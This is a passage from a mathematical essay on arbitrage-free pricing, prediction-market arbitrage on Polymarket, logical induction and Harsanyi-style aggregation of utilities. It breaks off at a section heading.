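In de Finetti's argument, one person posts all the prices, but prices in a financial market come from trades among many people, and nobody is responsible for making them consistent. An *arbitrage* is a trade that costs nothing, cannot lose money in any state and makes money in at least one. If no such trade exists, we can use the *fundamental theorem of asset pricing* to derive weights on the states from the prices of shares, bonds and other assets.

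### From prices to weights

Suppose there are finitely many states and a single period. Traders buy and sell assets today, and at the end of the period each asset pays an amount that depends only on the state. Traders pay no fees, may trade any quantity, and can borrow and lend at the same interest rate, assumed to be zero for now. They may sell an asset *short*, which means selling it without owning it and paying the buyer the amount due on it at the end of the period.

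A *state price* is today's price for a ticket that pays 1 in one particular state and nothing in the others. The theorem is that asset prices allow no arbitrage if and only if there are positive state prices such that every asset's price is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the price of its state. Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, call this a positive linear pricing rule. The tickets don't have to be for sale. If the interest rate is zero, the state prices add up to one, because a full set of tickets pays 1 for certain. They therefore have the form of a full-support prior under which every asset costs its average payoff.

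If such state prices exist, every asset, and therefore every combination of assets, has an average net gain of zero under them. An arbitrage would have a positive average gain because every state has a positive weight, so no combination of assets can be an arbitrage.

The converse uses the separation argument that gave a full-support prior for admissible rules in finite problems. Let G be the set of net gains that traders can achieve, with one coordinate for each state, and let T again be the set of points whose coordinates are non-negative and add up to one. A point in both sets would be an arbitrage, so without arbitrage the sets do not meet. As before, a hyperplane separates them, and its normal vector w has only positive entries. Traders can reverse or scale any trade, so if w·g were nonzero for some g in G, some multiple of g would cross the hyperplane. Therefore w·g is zero for every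 g in G, and dividing w by the sum of its entries gives the state prices.

Positive state prices exclude arbitrage just as full support excluded dominated rules. If a state price were zero, taking a free ticket for that state would be an arbitrage. An arbitrage dominates doing nothing, but not necessarily uniformly, because it may gain in only one state.

### A share with two possible values

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90. If q is the weight on 120, then 120q + 90(1 − q) = 100, so q = 1/3.

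A trader can build the ticket that pays 1 after a rise. She buys a thirtieth of a share for 3.33, using 3 of borrowed money and 0.33 of her own. Her holding will be worth 4 after a rise or 3 after a fall, which leaves her with 1 or 0 after she repays the loan. If someone offered 0.50 for this ticket because he thought a rise was as likely as a fall, she could sell him one, build it for 0.33 and keep 0.17 in either state, whatever she thought the share would do.

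*Viability and Arbitrage Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Burzoni, Riedel and Soner, 2021) gives the general formula. If the interest rate is r, and each unit of money invested in the share becomes u if the share rises or d if it falls, the weight on the rise is (1 + r − d)/(u − d). There is no arbitrage exactly when 1 + r lies strictly between d and u. In the example, raising the interest rate from 0 to 5% raises this weight from 1/3 to (1.05 − 0.9)/(1.2 − 0.9) = 1/2, even though the share's price and possible values stay the same. The state prices are the weights on the rise and the fall, each divided by 1 + r.

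### A third outcome

If interest is again zero but the share might also stay at 100, the weights on a rise, no change and a fall can be (q, 1 − 3q, 2q) for any q strictly between 0 and 1/3. For example, (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) both give the price of 100. Economists call such a market *incomplete*, because traders cannot build a ticket for every state from the assets on sale.

An option to buy the share for 100 at the end of the period is worth 20 after a rise and nothing otherwise. Any price between 0 and 6.67 for the option avoids arbitrage. If it trades at 4, the weight on a rise must be 0.2, and the only weights that fit are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The more kinds of asset people trade, the more closely prices determine the weights.

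The option also shows how the theorem differs from de Finetti's, a comparison that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made in 2008. At a price of 0, taking the option is an arbitrage, but whoever gives it away loses only if the share rises. At 6.67, a trader has an arbitrage if she sells the option, borrows 60 and buys two-thirds of a share. She breaks even if the share rises or falls and gains 6.67 if it stays at 100. Neither price leads to a sure loss, so both are coherent in de Finetti's sense, with weights of (0, 1, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3). His test therefore allows the end points of the price range, which the ban on arbitrage excludes. The ideas are still close, and *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) traces the theory of arbitrage back to him.

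The stricter requirement is harder to meet when there are infinitely many states. If the share could end at any price in an interval, no single probability distribution could give every possible price a positive probability. Financial models usually avoid the problem by fixing in advance which events have probability zero and ignoring gains that occur only in those events. Burzoni and colleagues do not fix these events in advance. They value each payoff at its highest average under a set of probability distributions, and require only that every gain they count as relevant has a positive average under at least one of them.

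### Why the weights are not the market's beliefs

Suppose every trader thinks the share with two possible values is equally likely to rise or fall. Its average value is then 105, but it can still sell for 100.

Each trader owns one share and has a job that pays 80 if the share rises and 10 if it falls, because both depend on the state of the economy. She will have 200 after a rise and 100 after a fall. Her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so a small extra sum is worth half as much to her at 200 as at 100. If she buys slightly more at a price of 100, the possible rise adds 0.5 × 20/200 = 0.05 per share to her expected utility, and the possible fall subtracts 0.5 × 10/100 = 0.05. So nobody wants to buy or sell at 100, and the weight on the rise is 1/3, although everyone gives it a probability of 1/2.

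In general, each weight is proportional to the probability of the state multiplied by the value of a little extra money in that state. The same product appeared when utility depended on the state. Here the traders have the same utility function in both states, but the weights still differ from their beliefs because the traders will be poorer after a fall.

Economists call these weights *risk-neutral probabilities* because they would be the beliefs of a trader who was content with the prices and cared only about her average wealth. Burzoni and colleagues construct such a trader to show that arbitrage-free prices could arise in some economy. In their two-state example, she is the only agent, and she has no reason to trade because she values every payoff by its average under the weights. A real market with the same prices need not contain anyone like her.

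Traders who disagree can produce the same weight. Suppose three traders with logarithmic utility have 100 each in cash and nothing else. One gives the rise a probability of 20%, and the other two give it 40%. At a share price of 100, the first wants to sell two shares short and the others want to buy one each, so the market clears. The weight of 1/3 is the average of their probabilities, although none of them gives the rise a probability of 1/3. If the first trader had 400 instead of 100, the weight would fall to about 27% and the share price to 98, even though no opinion had changed. With logarithmic utility and no other income, the weight is an average of the traders' probabilities in which each counts in proportion to the trader's wealth, so it depends partly on who is rich.

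### No arbitrage as a standard of rationality

If "unexploitable" means offering no arbitrage, an unexploitable market is probabilistically coherent in the sense that its prices agree with at least one full-support distribution. There may be many such distributions, and they may all be badly wrong. A trader who knew that the rise had a 90% chance could buy the share for 100 and gain 17 on average. This trade isn't an arbitrage, because she would lose 10 after a fall, so a market that offers it can still be unexploitable in this sense.

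Some writers define rationality as the absence of arbitrage. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, argue that this standard applies first to the market, and that individuals appear to optimise because they have adapted to the market. Where money is available, they equate the absence of arbitrage with maximising subjective expected utility in personal decisions, and with standard concepts of equilibrium in markets and games. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, builds a theory of choice on the principle that neither a person nor a group should offer an outside observer a riskless profit. The opening chapter has a section on the impossibility of measuring beliefs, so the theory does not depend on treating the weights as beliefs.

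A group can be exploited even if each member is coherent. Suppose one person will buy or sell tickets on rain at 0.3 and another will do so at 0.6. Each is coherent, but an outsider can buy from the first, sell to the second and keep 0.3 whether or not it rains. The two could have shared that gain by trading with each other until their prices met. Their opinions might still differ afterwards, like those of the three traders.

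It is harder to call either of them irrational, since they may never have met and finding someone to trade with takes effort. The principle is more convincing for an organised market, where people can see each other's prices and anyone can profit from a mismatch. Even there, it sets a standard for prices but does not give the market a utility function of its own.

### Limit orders

An analyst might suspect that traders dislike unknown odds if market prices put a weight of 1/3 on an event that happens half the time. Economists have used this dislike, called ambiguity aversion, to explain why shares have earned so much more than government bonds and why investors hold so few foreign shares. Greinecker and Kuzmics point out that these explanations assume people trade at a price they already know.

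In their example, an asset is worth −1 or 1, and a trader may buy or sell up to one unit. Suppose she doesn't mind known risks and thinks the chance of the higher value is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. As an expected-utility maximiser, she would buy a full unit at any price below 0. In a common model of ambiguity aversion, she may buy much less. With an ambiguity coefficient of 2, for instance, she buys about 0.55 of a unit at a price of −1/4. If every trader were this averse to ambiguity, the price would have to be low to attract buyers.

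If she must place limit orders, this cautious plan is a mistake for the same reason as the earlier trader's plan to stay out of the market at middling prices. She would do better in both states by buying a full unit below some cut-off price and selling a full unit above it. Greinecker and Kuzmics show that, when prices carry no information about value, every order without such a cut-off is uniformly dominated.

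Their general proof first uses an extension of Pearce's lemma to show that a limit order that is optimal under no prior does worse in every state than some random choice among orders. It then shows that a single order also does better than the original order in every state, so the trader does not need to randomise. An analyst cannot distinguish ambiguity-averse investors who use limit orders from expected-utility maximisers with the same attitude to risk, and so would have to explain the weight of 1/3 by that attitude and some prior, without ambiguity aversion as an additional cause.

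The result does not cover a few models in which people sometimes choose an option that another option beats in every state. It also requires traders to fix their orders before they see the price.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Prediction markets allow a direct test of whether real prices are coherent, because they sell something close to the theorem's tickets. On Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, a YES token pays $1 if an event happens and a NO token pays $1 if it does not. When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, a set of YES tokens, one for each outcome, will pay $1 in total, so the set should cost $1. A trader who buys the set for less and holds it until the market settles makes a certain profit.

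In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues examined markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that includes the US presidential election. They grouped each account's trades within windows of about an hour and compared what the account had paid with what its tokens would return. They estimate that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage. The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 transactions.

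| Source of profit | Estimate |
|---|---|
| YES and NO on the same outcome | $10.6 million |
| The different outcomes of one event | $29.0 million |
| Two logically related events | $0.1 million |

In a later study, *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) count only trades that they can link to a definite way of securing the profit. For the same twelve months they find $291,424, about 1% of the $29.0 million. For all the events they studied, listed by the end of 2025, their total is about $1.12 million. That total excludes $381,748 that three addresses made within seven minutes, because those trades looked more like coordinated transfers than competition.

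They exclude the first row of the table because Polymarket shows YES and NO as two views of one list of orders. The two views matched throughout a week of data from May 2026, except for 20 isolated discrepancies that they attribute to the data feed. They also require a trader to complete a set within ten minutes, or to convert the tokens into something else within about ten seconds of buying them. Saguillo and colleagues allowed an hour. They also let traders leave out unlikely outcomes, and added an estimated price for the missing tokens.

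These choices matter because prices may move while a trader spends an hour assembling a set, and a trader who leaves out an outcome loses her stake if it happens. Even a fast trader may have one order go through and another fail. Much of the larger figure may therefore be a reward for taking risks rather than arbitrage in the theorem's sense. The smaller figure leaves out profits that traders secured over more than ten minutes. It also includes some estimated values for tokens that traders had not yet sold.

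Part of the mispricing lasts because of how traders get their money back. In an event with outcomes A, B and C, NO tokens on A and B together pay $1 if A or B happens and $2 if C happens, the same as $1 in cash plus a YES token on C. Polymarket lets traders convert the two NO tokens into the cash and the YES token immediately, but not the reverse. A trader who buys underpriced NO tokens can therefore recover most of her money within seconds, while one who finds YES tokens underpriced must buy a YES token on every outcome and wait for the result.

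In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which YES tokens were too cheap and only 36 in which NO tokens were. They analysed the duration of 624 episodes, of which 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Conversions produced about 97% of the profit they could identify. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to $0.08 in early 2026. Growing competition would explain the fall, but changes in the kinds of markets on offer might too.

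A complete YES set that costs $0.98 may be correctly priced if the trader must wait six months for her dollar, since she could have earned interest elsewhere. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, treat a Polymarket price as a probability multiplied by a discount for this delay. In a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, NO traded at about $0.96 for months. A buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only by locking up her money for most of the year. Since a YES and a NO token together cost $1, YES traded at about $0.04, which would imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming if read as a probability. These prices are coherent, but they reflect the cost of waiting more than traders' beliefs about whether Christ would return.

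They estimate the average discount at 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method, using contracts that were almost certain to pay. Such contracts tend to look more underpriced the longer they have to run, and correcting for the discount removes 48% to 88% of this tendency. Some of the discount may reflect real doubts about the outcome, which would make the estimates too high.

Price differences between platforms are more persistent. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched over 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that about 6% were listed on more than one platform at the same time. Even in heavily traded markets, prices for equivalent bets typically differed by 2–4% after trading costs. Each platform's prices may be coherent, like those of the two people who disagree about rain, but here an outsider can't easily collect the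 difference. If she buys YES for $0.60 on one platform and NO for $0.37 on another, she can't cancel one against the other and must tie up $0.97 until both have settled.

She must also be sure that the two bets are on the same event. Kalshi, another prediction market, settles its bets on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses readings from LaGuardia Airport. On a day when the two readings fall on different sides of the threshold, she could lose both bets.

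## Markets that no trader with limited computing time can exploit

Traders may misprice two related bets for a while because nobody has noticed how the bets are related. In mathematics, finding such a relation can take unlimited work. The definition of π settles every claim about its digits, yet someone who has not done the calculation may reasonably price such a claim between 0 and 1. De Finetti's test rules out every such price. *Logical induction*, a theory published in 2016, uses a weaker test that a computer program can pass. A market fails this test only if some trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

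### Why full coherence is out of reach

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The claim is either true in every state or false in every state, so its only coherent price is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An agent who posts a price of 0.1 is open to a sure loss either way, although a bookmaker must calculate the digit to know whether to buy or sell. The laws of probability thus require the agent to be as sure of every true claim of this kind as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

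A computer can settle this claim quickly, but no program can do the same for the whole of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers functions that assign a probability to every sentence about the natural numbers and give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for these numbers. If the axioms rule out two sentences being true together, the probability that one or the other is true must be the sum of their probabilities. The paper proves that no program can calculate such a function to arbitrary accuracy.

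Their proof uses any such program to build another program that cannot exist. The new program goes through all the sentences in order and adds either the sentence or its negation to a list, always keeping the probability that everything on the list is true above zero. At least one of the two choices must keep it above zero, and the program can find one by calculating both probabilities more and more accurately until one is clearly positive. The list would decide every question in arithmetic without contradicting the axioms, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no program can produce such a list.

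Mercier and colleagues also show that some of these functions are *limit computable*, which means a program can produce estimates for each sentence that converge to the right value. But nobody can tell at any stage how far off the estimate is, or in which direction. They consider such a function no more useful to finite beings than one that nobody can calculate at all. The prices in logical induction also become coherent only in the limit, but the theory puts some requirements on them along the way.

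### Sentences, proofs and traders

In this theory, a *market* is a program that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence on each day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A *deductive process* adds proved sentences to a list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

Traders need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds*, each of which labels every sentence true or false. A world is plausible on day n if its labels respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and make every sentence on that day's list true. Plausible worlds serve as the states, but many of them are impossible because they contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. New proofs gradually eliminate these worlds.

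A *trader* buys and sells shares each day at that day's prices, and her orders may depend on all the prices so far. She must finish writing her strategy for day n within a number of steps given by some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³. Her orders must also vary continuously with the prices, which the construction below requires.

On any day, a trader's net worth in a world is the value of her shares there, plus the cash she has received and minus the cash she has spent. She *exploits* the market if two conditions hold:

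- For some number b, her net worth is at least −b on every day n and in every world that is plausible on day n.
- For every number c, however large, her net worth is above c on some day n in some world that is plausible on day n.

A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Suppose a sentence and its negation each cost 0.45 every day. A trader buys one share in each for 0.90. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth 1, and she gains 0.10 without waiting for a proof. If she does this every day, her net worth after n days is 0.10n in every plausible world. She exploits the market because her net worth never falls below zero and grows without limit.

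If the gap closes after a million days, however, she has made only 100,000, and the market may still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after someone changes its prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. The criterion therefore allows the gap on any given day, as long as it does not last forever.

The gap cannot keep returning to the same size either. Let g be 1 minus the sum of the two prices. A trader who buys g shares in each sentence, or sells |g| shares if g is negative, gains g² in every plausible world. If g returns to 0.10 on infinitely many days, she makes 0.01 each time and never loses anything, so her profits grow without limit.

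Other profits depend on a proof. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs 0.50 every day, and its proof arrives on day 100. A trader who buys one share a day could have lost up to 49.50 by day 99, because some plausible worlds still make the sentence false. From day 100, every share she owns is worth 1, so her net worth grows by 0.50 a day and she exploits the market.

A trader can even profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "X or Y" but neither X nor Y. She buys ten shares in X at 0.20 and ten in Y at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "X or Y" is proved, her shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world. If she can keep buying at these prices, she exploits the market, even though neither share ever pays out.

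### Prices at which a trader cannot gain

Setting prices that one known trader cannot exploit is easier than it sounds. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had earlier based a theory of probability on games between three players, Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. In one such game, from *Defensive forecasting*, Skeptic announces how many tickets on an event she will buy at each possible price, where a negative number means she will sell. Forecaster then chooses the price, and Reality decides whether the event happens.

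If Skeptic's order varies continuously with the price, Forecaster can always prevent her from gaining. He sets the price at 0 if she would not buy at 0, and at 1 if she would not sell at 1. Otherwise she would buy at 0 and sell at 1, so there is some price in between at which she would do neither, and he chooses that one. For example, if she buys 0.7 − p tickets at price p, he sets the price at 0.7 and she makes no trade. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits a general version of this result to Akimichi Takemura in 2004 and derives it from an earlier lemma by Leonid Levin.

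Shafer and Vovk had also found betting strategies that correspond to laws of probability. As *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* explains, such a strategy makes Skeptic very rich if the law fails, without risking her bankruptcy. Forecaster can therefore make forecasts that conform to a law by choosing prices that keep the corresponding strategy from making money.

Suppose instead that Skeptic buys one ticket at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price. Reality can then make the event happen when she buys and not happen when she sells, so she gains at least 0.5 whatever the forecast. Forecaster can reduce this gain by randomising. If he tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.5, and Reality must move without seeing the result, Skeptic's average gain is only 0.0005. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) shows that randomised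 methods of this kind follow from the continuous case if we smooth out Skeptic's jumps.

Sentences about a market's own prices create the same difficulty. One example is "Today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and a share is worth 1; otherwise it is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader whose orders could jump at 0.5 would profit at every price. If her orders must vary continuously with the price, there is always some price at which she is unwilling to trade. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see prices.

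A trader may want to trade in many sentences at once, and her order for one may depend on the price of another. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a rule that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares she would buy, or lowers it by the number she would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices she buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so she cannot gain in any world.

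These prices may be irrational numbers, which a program cannot write out in full, so the program searches through lists of rational prices until it finds a list at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ in every world. For each list, it has to check only finitely many cases, because each day's orders involve finitely many sentences. The trader's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

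### Combining all the traders

A logical inductor must not be exploitable by any polynomial-time trader, and there are infinitely many such traders. Garrabrant and colleagues list them all and combine them into one pool. Trader k joins on day k, so the pool is always finite.

For each trader and each positive whole number b, "Logical Induction" first defines a version of the trader with budget b, which scales down its orders so that its net worth never falls below −b in any plausible world. The pool combines all these versions, giving the version of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^−(k+b). The most the pool can lose is the sum of each budget times its weight, which is 2.

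Each day, the program uses the single-trader method to set prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing, so the pool's total gain stays below 1. The third trader with a budget of 5 has a weight of 1/256. If her net worth reached 768 in some plausible world, she would contribute 3 to the pool's gain. The rest of the pool cannot lose more than 2, so the pool would have gained at least 1, which is impossible.

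The same calculation limits every budgeted trader's gains to less than 3 × 2^(k+b). A trader who exploited the market would have some lower limit on her net worth, so a large enough budget would never affect her orders. Her gains would then stay below a fixed number, but exploiting the market requires unlimited gains. So no polynomial-time trader exploits these prices.

### What follows from the criterion

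The proof of each result below shows that if the prices lacked the stated property, some polynomial-time trader could exploit them. The results assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually eliminates every world that contradicts the axioms, and no others.

The price of each sentence converges. If a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6. She would gain at least 0.2 each time and would limit her risk by never owning more than one share.

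The limiting prices are coherent. They form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms, so every theorem has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0. If a sentence is neither provable nor refutable, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If such a price fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share for 0.50 or less, another for 0.25 or less, and so on. She would spend at most 1 in total, but in worlds where the sentence is true, the value of her shares would grow without limit.

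Those worlds remain plausible forever because nobody can refute the sentence, but she never collects any money because nobody can prove it either. A logical inductor must therefore avoid some trades that would never cost anyone any money, and in this respect the criterion is more demanding than a ban on guaranteed profits.

Prices can also become accurate before proofs arrive. Suppose a polynomial-time program writes out one theorem for each day n. The first takes 1 day to prove, the second 10, the third 100, and so on. In a logical inductor, the nth theorem's price on day n still approaches 1. If it were below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at such a price, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 0.1 and start again, never having more than 0.9 at risk.

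The trader may have to wait billions of days for each gain, so the argument works only if waiting costs her nothing. If traders could earn interest on their cash, a theorem with a distant proof might not be worth buying even at a low price, as with Polymarket bets that take a long time to settle.

The prices also come to reflect logical relations between undecided sentences. Suppose that for each input n, the axioms prove that a slow program outputs exactly one of 0, 1 or 2. Once n is large enough, the prices on day n of "the output for n is 0", "the output for n is 1" and "the output for n is 2" will add up to nearly 1, even if the output could not be computed until much later.

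If efficient traders can find no pattern in a sequence of claims, the prices approach the frequency with which the claims are true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claims that certain extremely distant digits of π are sevens. If no efficient method that uses the market's prices can pick out positions where sevens are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1. Someone with enough time to calculate the digits could still make unlimited profits by buying shares in the true claims at 0.1, but the criterion rules out exploitation only by polynomial-time traders.

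### No useful bound on speed

All these results concern what happens eventually, and nobody can calculate in general how long it will take. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of 1. We could then find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching both for a proof and for a day after the computed one on which the price was still too low. An unprovable sentence has a limiting price below 1, so one of the two searches would always succeed. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can compute these days.

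The algorithm is also extremely slow. Each day it simulates a growing number of traders, then searches through possible price lists by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues say they do not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no program can carry out but has influenced practical methods for combining forecasts. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory of logical induction sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a given task needs.

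We also cannot tell from a finite record of prices whether a market is a logical inductor. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if we replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense. The criterion is therefore little help to someone who wants to check a forecaster's answers today. The consistency tests for language models can at least measure violations in a single batch of answers.

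### Exploitation compared with dominance

Garrabrant and colleagues describe the logical induction criterion as a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books. It resembles a complete class theorem less, because such a theorem compares an agent's rule with the other rules available to her in the same decision. Logical induction instead compares a series of prices with the strategies of outside traders, who have limited computing time but unlimited days on which to trade.

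A market can pass this test even if its forecasts are dominated. Suppose that on day 23 a logical inductor prices a sentence and its negation at 0.45 each. The total Brier penalty is 0.505 whichever is true, compared with 0.50 for prices of 0.5 each. Correcting that day's prices would therefore improve the forecasts in every state, but the market is a logical inductor with or without the correction.

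The two kinds of theorem also yield probabilities in different ways. In a finite problem, a rule is undominated exactly when it is optimal under some full-support prior. A logical inductor's prices need not agree with any probability distribution on any particular day. They do agree with one in the limit, but a market can meet that condition without being a logical inductor, because its prices could become coherent without it ever pricing a theorem highly before the proof is found. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm by Demski that is also coherent in the limit, and they consider the main advantage of their own to be that it learns sooner.

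The prices need not be anyone's beliefs. A trader who notices that a sentence costs less than its double negation can buy the sentence and sell the double negation without knowing what either means or having an opinion about whether they are true. Her trades help make the prices consistent. The algorithm combines many strategies of this kind, none of which has to include a view of mathematics as a whole.

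John Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019) argues that every logical inductor, however its program works, has the same prices as some prediction market. This is plausible because a rich participant could offer to buy or sell any sentence at the inductor's prices. A polynomial-time trader who can lose only a limited amount can also win only a limited amount from her, since otherwise he would exploit those prices. With a large enough fortune, she can therefore hold the market at those prices forever against any finite number of such traders.

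Like the complete class theorem, this result describes how we can represent something that passes a test. Wentworth notes that we can build a logical inductor without simulating a market of traders, so the program may contain nothing like a trader, just as an agent with an undominated rule may never have considered a prior. He also suggests that many conditions people associate with utility functions lead to markets instead when we relax the assumptions.

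### From prices to choices

Logical induction assigns prices to sentences but does not model preferences. Its algorithm does not choose actions, or even which questions to work on next. An agent could use the prices as probabilities and maximise expected utility, but the logical induction criterion provides neither the utilities nor a reason to do so.

The prices could still be useful to an agent that has to predict another agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses programs that can read each other's code and must decide whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and either finds one within its time limit or does not. A logical inductor would give a price to the sentence "the opponent cooperates" and revise that price while the search continued.

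*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea directly to choices. The main theories of rational choice assume *logical omniscience*, meaning that an agent can carry out every relevant calculation. This assumption can lead to contradictions when the agent's surroundings contain a description of her, for example when other players predict what she will do.

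In their theory, traders are replaced by hypotheses, which recommend actions and promise rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. Suppose that each day she can choose between a certain 0.5 and a share in a new arithmetical claim. One hypothesis recommends the share whenever the claim has a certain form, and promises an average reward of 0.9. If her tests confirm this, she should follow it, even if she cannot prove any of the claims herself. If another hypothesis promises 0.9 and delivers 0.2, she can go back to the certain 0.5, but she must test the hypothesis again from time to time. She can keep the average reward she loses in these tests close to zero by running them less and less often.

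This standard applies directly to her choices, and she can meet it without offering bets to anyone. But it takes the rewards as given, so it does not show that an agent must have a utility function. Like logical induction, it allows any finite number of mistakes, because she can postpone each test for as long as she likes.

When several such agents play a game, each learns about an environment that includes the others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" about the strategies to which they can converge. Folk theorems in game theory usually show that repeated play can sustain many outcomes, including cooperation between players who would each gain in the short run by cheating. The outcome these agents reach may therefore depend on how they happen to learn, even if all of them are rational in this sense.

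## Groups that leave no improvement for all their members

Players who each choose well for themselves can still end up with an outcome they would all like to change. A group's choice is *Pareto-efficient* when no available alternative is better for one member and worse for none. This is the definition of admissibility with people in place of states.

Suppose Alice and Bob must jointly choose one of the earlier actions A = (1, 10), B = (2, 2) and C = (10, 1), where the first number is now Alice's utility and the second is Bob's. B is inefficient, because a fair coin toss between A and C gives each of them 5.5 on average instead of 2. The separation argument that gave a prior for an admissible rule now gives a weight for each person, such that a given efficient choice has the highest weighted sum of utilities. If there are finitely many options and the group can randomise, every weight can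 be positive. In *Complete Class*, Demski calls the match between the two theorems a mathematical pun and warns that a sum over people and a sum over possible worlds need not mean the same thing.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar formula by another route. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considers an observer who judges lotteries on behalf of a group. The theorem, as Mongin (1994) states it, has two assumptions:

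- Each member ranks lotteries by the average of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function uᵢ, and the observer ranks them by the average of another such function, u.
- Whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. Economists call this *Pareto indifference*.

It follows that u = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b for some numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b.

Pareto indifference requires the observer to value two lotteries equally if they give every member the same expected utility. Her valuation therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries at known odds averages the members' expected utilities and her valuations in the same proportions, so her valuation must be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

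These weights may be negative. For example, an observer who ranks every lottery in the opposite order to Alice satisfies Pareto indifference. To get positive weights, we must also assume that the observer prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member prefers it and the others find it at least as good.

Demski describes his result as a variant of Harsanyi's, but both its assumptions and its conclusion are weaker. Harsanyi's observer can rank all lotteries, which a committee may be unable to do if each member holds a veto, and she uses the same weights for every choice. Demski assumes only that the group has made one efficient choice, and its weights may change from one menu to the next. The earlier worst-case maximiser, whose weights differed between her two menus, corresponds to a committee that always gives its two members equal utility.

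### What the weights measure

Neither theorem requires equal weights. The commenter jessicata objected that utilitarians usually count everyone's benefits equally, and Demski agreed that efficiency shows only that "some" weights exist. He thinks other considerations could favour equal weights, just as they might favour a spread-out prior.

Equal weights also have no clear meaning until we can compare Alice's utility with Bob's. As with states, only the product of weight and payoff affects the ranking, so doubling all of Alice's utilities and halving her weight doesn't change the group's choices. Nebel describes the philosopher John Broome's view that the weights provide the comparison. On this view, when we judge that a benefit to Alice counts for more than some benefit to Bob, we are also judging how large the two benefits are.

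Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem has little to do with utilitarianism, because a number constructed from someone's choices among lotteries may not measure how well off she is. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) reply by starting with a utilitarian who already ranks riskless outcomes by their total well-being. If she can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem implies that she evaluates outcomes by a weighted version of her total. This answers Sen only for someone who already has a utilitarian measure of well-being.

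The weights may also have played no part in the choice, as jessicata pointed out about Nash bargaining. Suppose Alice and Bob can agree on any point on the line from (12, 0) to (0, 6), and both get 0 if they fail to agree. They settle on (6, 3), where the product of their gains is highest. Alice loses two units of utility for each unit Bob gains, so the supporting weights are 1/3 for Alice and 2/3 for Bob. But every point on the line has the same weighted sum, so the weights don't determine which one they choose. If Alice could get 4 without an agreement, her stronger bargaining position would move the outcome to (8, 2), and the weights would stay the same.

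### When members disagree about the facts

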